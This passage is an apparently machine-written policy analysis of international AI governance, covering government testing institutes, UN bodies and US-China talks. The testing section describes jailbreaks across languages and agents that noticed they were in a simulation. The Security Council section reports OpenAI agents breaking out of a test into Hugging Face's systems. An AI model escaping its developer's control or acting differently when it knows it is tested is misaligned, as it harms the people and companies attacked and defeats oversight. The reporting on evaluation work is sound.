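So far governments have mostly circulated and discussed the assessments. Australia's government published a summary of the findings by Bengio and colleagues and named its nominee to the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The Panel's report informed the Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to Tanner and colleagues. Bengio recalled that member states asked a lot of questions about the AI divide, concentration of power and sovereignty when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June. These were already the main concerns of developing countries, so the Panel may have done more to give them better figures than to raise new concerns.

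None of this is a change of policy. It may be too early to expect one from the Panel, but the first Safety Report has been out since January 2025, and its clearest effect has been on other scientists' work.

The reports are probably most useful to governments that have no experts of their own. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. For officials in these countries, a free summary of the evidence may be the only briefing that doesn't come from a company or a larger state.

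Judging by funding, governments don't yet value the work highly. The Panel's members won 117 votes in the General Assembly, but only three governments appear on its list of donors. According to Mila, the next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027.

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it does not test models. This is one of its main problems, and more money would not solve it. The Safety Report does not test models either. The Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A ministry that wants to check those results has to test the models itself or find somebody who can.

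## Government testing institutes and their joint work

Several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models. Nine countries and the EU have linked theirs in an international network, which is arguably the most practical product of the summits. Its members have learned a good deal about how to test models, but the network has had much less influence on which models companies release.

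### How an institute tests a model

An institute first has to get hold of the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, and the institute can then run it without asking anyone. Otherwise the institute has to ask the developer, who decides how long the access lasts and how much of the system the testers can see. In 2024 the American and British institutes got early access to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1. In both cases they had only a "limited period", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. (NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute.)

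The testers check whether a model has abilities that could help someone do serious harm, and how well its safeguards work. In April 2024 the British institute tested public models on hacking, chemistry and biology, acting autonomously, and safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. In one common hacking test, the testers hide a piece of text in a computer system and count how often the model finds it.

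Chemistry tests are harder to design because the same procedure can make a useful material or a dangerous one. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about such chemistry that it developed with the American institute. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful purpose for it. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train their models on it.

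An institute reports to the government department it belongs to and may also publish a summary. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and published the results on 19 November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier.

Neither institute could have stopped that release, because neither has the legal power to license models. The EU's AI Office is the exception among the network's members, because it is part of the European Commission, which can order a model off the EU market.

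### The international network

The Seoul summit produced a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. In November 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. MeriTalk reported that the meeting also brought more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

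The American institute then dropped the word "safety" from its name, as Britain's had. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and the latest name change fits that order.

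In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The founding mission statement had included suggesting solutions to the risks of advanced AI, but the new purpose is narrower and concentrates on methods of measurement. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. It had limited effect on the joint tests, because these had been about method from the start.

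The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms, and covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, as well as what records to keep.

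### What the joint exercises found

The network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Three ran tests, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Ten | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts across ten languages; hacking |
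| July 2025 | Nine, without the United States | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9 per cent. The three teams shared their code and found that the scores differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and their software extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

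The reading test produced a wider gap, and this time there was no mistake to correct. The Americans scored the model at 82.7 and the British at 73.3. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the British team used basic ones. Both methods are reasonable, since the American one shows more of what the model can do and the British one is closer to what a casual user would get.

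The second exercise tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses safe and relevant, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules). In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

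A language model also graded the responses, and in Japanese its grades differed from the human reviewers' 18.9 per cent of the time. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The automated grader accepted the reply because it included cautions, but the human reviewer rejected it for encouraging the test.

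Translation also caused problems. Canadian reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers against Canadian law. They found that one prompt about violating copyright no longer worked because it concerned T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The third exercise tested agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other on fraud and data leaks. The models and tasks differed from those in the second exercise, which limits comparison with its less alarming results. The scoring also counted some technical failures as safety failures. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, so part of the low score reflects a lack of skill. Some agents noticed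 that they were in a simulation, and a few completed a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life.

Automated graders did worse here than in the second exercise. They disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking part of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office deliberately varied the settings. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. More randomness in the output worsened one model's performance, but the choice of benchmark affected results far more than any setting. These findings are consistent with the first exercise, because the three institutes had agreed on a common setup beforehand, which probably removed the kind of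 mismatch that had lowered Singapore's mathematics score.

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada has no documented model runs either, so national income can't fully explain the pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The arrangement limits what the network can do for poorer members, because a country that only supplies tasks and translations still can't test a model by itself.

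Smaller groups have continued the work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up on the third exercise with a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

### Early access in the United States

Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI, the American institute, announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It therefore seemed well placed to run any wider scheme for early access.

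But Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework for early access in June 2026, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, while NIST is only consulted (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

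The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). It also cut the planned access period from 90 days to 30, Mondaq reports.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

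Involving the NSA in testing hacking skills makes sense because it knows more about real attacks than a standards agency does and can't publish all of it. But other governments can't compare their results with tests they aren't allowed to see. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework also tests hacking. That leaves open who should check for help with biological weapons, though CAISI's separate agreements may fill that gap. Tanner and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether the new framework would connect to the institute's work at all.

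CAISSI is poorly equipped to fill it. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, published in Independent en Español. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

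Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but even with more money, the centre would be of limited use to anyone outside Washington if it didn't publish its findings.

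### China outside the network

No Chinese institute belongs to the network, and none appears among the participants in the three exercises. The network still tested how well safeguards work in Chinese. Singapore ran the Mandarin prompts in the second exercise, Australia repeated them, and Canada reviewed the answers in Cantonese.

In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capabilities. The invitation is broad enough to include the network's members, though Tanner and colleagues mention none that accepted. If the initiative grows separately from the network, Chinese and Western evaluators could develop different tests for the same danger and struggle to agree on what the results mean. Bessent has proposed exchanging testing methods with Beijing, which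 would help, but the exchange would be between the two governments and not through the network.

Members can download and test Chinese models whose weights are public. They have no agreed way to examine one before its release.

### How useful the testing is

The best argument for the network is that its members learned from one exercise to the next. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, after mismatches in the first exercise, members agreed on common software and instructions for the hacking tests in the second, which saved time afterwards. In the third, they used two automated graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in. Institutes working alone would probably have found some of these errors later or not at all. The network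 also has an unusually clear link to the summits, because it grew directly out of the Seoul statement.

The most serious weakness of this joint work is its dependence on developers. Adan and colleagues note that many rigorous audits need more than access to a model's inputs and outputs, and that evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings for fear of losing access. Using open models only partly avoids the problem, because the most capable models are mostly closed. Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year, renewable access, including to a model's internal workings where a test needs it. Developers have little reason to offer that to ten governments unless a law or a large customer requires it.

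The network also has no common pass mark. In its summary of the second exercise, it warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "unsafe or appropriate for release". This caution is justified, because institutes have to agree on how to measure before anyone can sensibly agree on a pass mark. If a regulator had required 90 per cent on the mathematics test (an invented figure), Singapore would at first have failed a model that the United States passed comfortably, because of a software setting.

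Engineers can estimate how much a model helps a novice with a nerve agent, but deciding how much help is too much is a political choice. Ministers said in Seoul that they would propose such thresholds, but they haven't. France's institute recommends deciding, before a test begins, which decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision. The joint exercises have mainly informed decisions about how to run the next test.

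The test results don't bind anyone, either. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public when the institutes tested them, so a bad score could not have delayed their release. A company may still fix a flaw that testers find, and a minister may use a finding to argue for a law. But the American order that halted Fable 5 rested on export controls, not on any power of the testing institute. The EU is better placed to act on test results, because its AI Office takes part in the network's exercises and helps enforce the AI Act. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them against a model that tests badly.

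## The United Nations: General Assembly, Global Dialogue and Security Council

The network of testing institutes has ten members, and China isn't one of them. Every government has a seat at the United Nations, but few of them could test a frontier model. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has adopted several non-binding texts on AI and set up a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Security Council, whose 15 members can make decisions that bind every member state, has held formal meetings on AI since 2023 but has apparently adopted nothing on frontier AI.

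### From the 2024 resolutions to the Global Dialogue

The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted the resolution, which encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft about helping developing countries acquire the skills and computing power to use AI. The United States and China each supported the other's resolution, which carried little risk because both resolutions are only recommendations.

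UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a more permanent arrangement. In 2023 he had created a one-year, 39-member advisory body, with company executives, officials and academics from countries including the United States and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. On 22 September 2024, governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy annexed to the broader Pact for the Future.

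Member states still had to decide how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. Negotiations in New York took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and ended with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects. The first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the main concern of the American resolution, and the second is capacity-building, the main concern of the Chinese one. The other five are AI's social and economic effects, the compatibility of different countries' rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software and models. Governments and other participants are supposed to discuss these subjects and share what has worked, but the list doesn't oblige them to agree on anything.

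### What consensus adoption required

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025) presents this consensus as a sign of broad support. There probably was broad support, but consensus at the UN means only that no delegation asked for a vote. A government can dislike a text, let it through, and explain afterwards that it doesn't feel committed.

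The sponsors didn't legally need consensus, because the Assembly can adopt most resolutions by a simple majority. They presumably wanted it because a forum meant to include every country would look much weaker if a major power had voted against creating it. But seeking consensus gives each delegation some influence over the wording, because any of them can threaten to call a vote.

Several features of the resolution would have made it easier for a reluctant government to stay silent. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and has no budget of its own. Its two co-chairs write a summary on their own authority, so no delegation has to accept a negotiated declaration. Together, these features produced a forum that threatens no government. It is not publicly known which of them were demanded and which the drafters offered in advance.

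Less than six months later, the United States objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue and forced the vote on the Panel's members.

### Why the Dialogue covers only civilian AI

The resolution limits the Dialogue to the "non-military domain", a restriction that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. In a June 2025 draft, they noted only that the Global Digital Compact itself concerned the non-military domain. In the 24 June version, they wrote that the new resolution focused on non-military AI and did "not touch" military development or use. By 17 July, they had also restricted the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and that wording remained in the final text.

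A resolution that merely "focuses" on civilian AI would have let a co-chair add a session on autonomous weapons, whereas the final wording lets any delegation object to one.

The drafts don't show who asked for the change. It partly follows the Compact and the American resolution of March 2024, which had both already excluded military AI. The Assembly also has a separate track for military AI, which it began with another resolution in December 2024. Countries with advanced armed forces tend to prefer specialised talks among diplomats to an open conference that companies and campaigners attend.

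The line between civilian and military uses is hard to draw for general-purpose models, since the same model can find a software flaw for a criminal or for an army. The resolution allowed delegates in Geneva to discuss only the criminal use. They could also discuss a commercial model that escapes its developer's control, which clearly comes under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The civilian limit therefore can't explain why they paid so little attention to loss of control.

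### The first Dialogue in Geneva

Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said it should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", as ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, reported. San Francisco is where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. At a briefing where Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, spoke, organisers said they aimed to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

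The UN's agenda grouped the seven subjects into four themes: opportunities and implications, bridging divides, safe and compatible approaches, and human rights. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the first day opened with a ceremony and the Scientific Panel's report. Governments then had two hours for speeches in plenary, and companies, researchers and civil society groups had one hour. In the afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and divides ran at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them.

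Published attendance figures differ. EJIL: Talk! cites the official figure from the UN's FAQ, which is more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number of participants but "more than 170 countries". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower numbers: over 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and more than 60 ministers. Nobody has explained the gap, though the higher figure may include people who registered but did not attend. On any of these counts, far more countries came to Geneva than have signed any of the summit declarations, and about 20 to 30 UN members did not attend.

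The co-chairs found four "areas of emerging convergence", according to the extract of their summary from UN ODET, the UN's digital office:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
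- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments, if any, would dispute the four areas of convergence. They closely follow the agenda, except that they leave out the safety of AI systems. The agenda's third theme combined safety with the compatibility of national rules, but only compatibility was included, in the fourth area.

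Tanner and colleagues report that participants in that summer's AI conferences generally agreed that independent safety evaluators were needed in addition to the government institutes. This specific and useful idea could have been a fifth area of convergence, but the co-chairs may have left it out because they thought its support came mainly from experts, not governments.

The co-chairs' summary also seems to overstate agreement on human rights. The Group of 77's statement did not mention them, and EJIL: Talk! found that neither did a statement from a separate group of governments that promotes AI capacity-building. These were short speeches, so the groups may not oppose including human rights, but the omissions give little reason to think they agree. The summary records what the two ambassadors who co-chaired heard, and no government has to sign it.

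None of the four areas includes a new commitment. That was a serious omission for countries that came to Geneva wanting computers and training. In its statement to the dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises that governments had already made.

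### One more session, in New York

The Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year but scheduled only two meetings, so the mandate covers only one more, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide on the Dialogue's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

The second Dialogue could matter more than the first. The resolution requires its co-chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and to send the result to the review. This is harder than the co-chairs' job in Geneva, where they could give their own account of where views converged. In 2027 governments will have to accept the wording, and a delegation can object to a sentence it dislikes, such as one on loss of control.

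The result may well look like the four points from Geneva. Even so, the negotiation will show at least the people in the room which governments want severe risks among the priorities and which want them left out. The summary of the first Dialogue shows very little about that.

### The Security Council's meetings

A different country presides over the Security Council each month and usually picks a subject for a high-level "signature event". Four countries have used their month to hold a major meeting on AI.

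| Date | Convened by | Chair | Briefers | Resolution or presidential statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Foreign Secretary James Cleverly | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| December 2024 | United States | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Guterres; Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | None |
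| 24 to 26 September 2025 | South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face; Bengio | None reported |

The first three meetings covered AI broadly. Security Council Report's preview, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said the South Korean organisers wanted members to discuss AI's benefits for peacekeeping and conflict prevention as well as its risks. So many governments asked to speak that the debate ran over into two more days, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

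The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, calls the 2026 meeting the Security Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Before the meeting, a European diplomat told The Straits Times that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delangue, its co-founder, told the Council that his staff had defended themselves with a Chinese model because comparable American ones came with more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The incident is a strong argument for discussing AI safety in a forum that includes both the American and Chinese governments.

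The Council has no technical staff who could examine such an incident, so it heard about it from the head of the company responsible and the co-founder of the company attacked. *Aware but Unwired*, a report the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the meeting, lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI.

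Council members have also discussed AI in "Arria-formula" meetings (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). These are informal gatherings that members organise outside the official programme, and they can't produce decisions. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held another on trustworthy AI in April 2025.

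### Why the Council has adopted nothing on frontier AI

None of the four main meetings is known to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement. The UN's account of the 2025 debate and news reports of the 2026 meeting describe speeches and mention no agreed text. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council has "issued statements" as well as debated AI, but it doesn't connect those statements with these meetings.

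The Security Council's voting rules explain much of this. Holding a meeting is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto it, and a Council president who wants to discuss AI usually can. A resolution on substance needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A presidential statement carries less weight than a resolution but needs the agreement of all 15 members, so even an elected member without a veto can block it.

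If France had drafted a resolution requiring every country to make its frontier developers submit to outside testing before release, the United States would almost certainly have vetoed it. (No such draft is known.) Most of the duty would have fallen on American companies, and Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that the Council should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme". France could then have weakened the text so that it only encouraged countries to test models at home, which Kratsios might have accepted because his government was already doing some of that. If adopted, the weaker text would have been the Council's first resolution on frontier AI, but it would not have required developers to do anything new.

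The Security Council does not seem to have voted on an AI resolution so far, so no member has vetoed one. The veto has its effect earlier, when diplomats decide what is worth drafting.

Other countries besides the United States are also obstacles. Security Council Report found that some members would rather leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russian diplomats in particular worried that the Council might pre-empt separate UN talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons. In 2026 China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but Beijing would probably not let the Council impose inspections on Chinese laboratories. The Center on International Cooperation concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed for even a standing agenda item on AI, let alone a dedicated body.

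Security Council members can disagree over wording on technology even when they broadly agree on the subject. On 11 September 2026, they were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and over new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### What the Council could do if its members agreed

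The Security Council can act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. Governments around the world rewrote their laws as a result, and no summit declaration on AI has had nearly as much effect.

The same route exists for AI. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that something is a threat to the peace, and it can then impose binding duties. For example, a resolution modelled on 1373 might oblige every state to criminalise the use of AI to make biological weapons. This would be among the easier duties for the permanent members to accept, since none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. However, the Center on International Cooperation says the question of when AI amounts to a threat to the peace remains underdeveloped.

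The 2001 precedent is limited because the five permanent members then had a common enemy, were not being asked to restrain an industry they hoped would make them richer and stronger, and acted after thousands of people had died. Australia disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion on the day of the 2026 meeting, but the Council still adopted nothing. Apparently, an incident has to be much worse than that before members drop their usual objections.

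For now, members are working around their disagreements. The Center on International Cooperation recommended in September that they make better use of the tools they already have, such as regular briefings and expert groups. On 18 November, an informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, Global Issues reported. Six days later, the Council discussed how AI and drones are changing war, and Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. The expert group could eventually give the Council advice that doesn't come from an AI developer, but it cannot make decisions, and its subject is much wider than frontier AI.

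### Whether universality is worth the slowness

The best argument for working through the UN is that dangerous AI can affect countries that have no part in building it. If the United States and China wrote the rules by themselves, the other 191 UN members would have to live with rules they had no say in. A rule that all members had helped write would be more legitimate, and a government that broke it would find it harder to dismiss it as a foreign imposition.

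Universality also has a practical use. If the countries that host frontier developers adopted strict rules, a company could move its training to a country without them, provided it could get enough chips and electricity there. A minimum standard shared by more countries would leave fewer places to move to.

But the UN has been very slow. In September 2024, governments decided to hold a Dialogue, and the first one took place almost 22 months later, by which time developers had replaced their best models several times. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, also criticised the slowness of the Security Council, whose permanent members still reflect the world of 1945. It argued that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Resolution 1373 suggests that political disagreement causes more delay than the procedures do.

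The lack of binding power is the more serious objection. The Assembly can't make the United States or China regulate a company, and either country can veto a Council attempt to do so. Most of the developers whose models could cause a catastrophe are based in those two countries. A text that 190 countries support and those two ignore might do a lot for the world's schools and clinics without changing the most dangerous models.

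The UN is therefore poorly placed to make a handful of companies test, secure and occasionally hold back their next models, but much better placed for work that every country has to do for itself, such as outlawing certain misuse or preparing hospitals and power grids for attacks. Governments have been slow to start on this less dramatic work too.

### The UN as a coordinator of other bodies

Some people think the UN should connect existing bodies rather than make rules. Much of the UN's own language supports this view. Guterres told the Council in 2025 that the Panel and the Dialogue should "reduce fragmentation" (transcript in UN, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). López presented the Dialogue as a way to connect existing initiatives, and the co-chairs' summary calls for more "coherence and complementarity" among them. The Center on International Cooperation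 sees coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China agreement on incidents and the UN's processes all advancing at once, and suggests they might eventually come together at the UN.

Coordination seems the most realistic role for the UN over the next few years, because there is plenty to coordinate and it requires neither new powers nor the Security Council. For instance, the Western-led testing network and the Chinese institute that wants to pool benchmarks could present their methods at the same session in New York, so that ministries in Nairobi or Jakarta could compare them. Lawyers and scientists could at least learn that they mean different things by "systemic risk".

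The UN cannot require other organisations to accept its coordination. Even Britain, a permanent member of the Security Council, is seeking its main results outside the UN. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards". China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, although it also says that the UN should lead.

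Developing countries also have reason to be wary. If the important decisions come from the G7, the OECD or a deal between two presidents, and the UN only coordinates them, it could end up explaining rules to countries that had no say in them. The Dialogue can avoid this only if governments outside those groups can change decisions before they are final. The consultations for the 2027 session are their first chance to try.

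## The United States and China: direct talks and rival groupings

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between Washington and Beijing could affect dangerous models more directly than a text that all 193 UN members endorse. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, then held no more for over two years. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to build a channel for warning each other about incidents, and reportedly agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. No developer seems to have changed its plans as a result.

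### From Geneva to Beijing

The first talks took place in Geneva, six months after the two governments agreed to hold them, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The delegations seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing, whose science, industry, internet and economic planning agencies took part in supporting roles, saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. Holding the meeting would itself go some way towards Beijing's aim, but reducing risk would take further work.

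In August 2024, China's account of talks between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suggested that a second round of the AI dialogue was close, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). That round never took place under Biden, but in November, two months before he left office, he and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories calls this the most significant result of a modest process.

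The promise required little of either government, because neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. It also does not exclude AI from the steps before a launch order. Software could sort radar signals and generate a warning that an attack had begun, and a president with minutes to decide might find it hard to reject that warning. Still, the promise rules out a specific use of AI, which few of the summit texts do.

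Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the world's two leading AI powers had gone so long without such a dialogue.

The presidents left open what the dialogue would cover. The Chinese announcement gave no details, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said both countries should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent's aim is less demanding, because the two governments can agree to keep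 models away from terrorists without limiting what their own laboratories build. Xie's proposal would also require them to examine their own models.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

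Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the 25th, and China published its own on the 26th. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both, each three sentences long.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
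| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese sentences are so alike that officials probably negotiated one text, and each side then used its own terms. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept its own.

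The difference in names should not matter, because both terms refer to AI in general, but it could cause trouble if a later official took the American term literally. For example, if someone used a cheap, fairly crude model to help shut down a hospital, that would clearly be an AI incident, but a government that preferred to stay quiet could argue that nothing superintelligent was involved.

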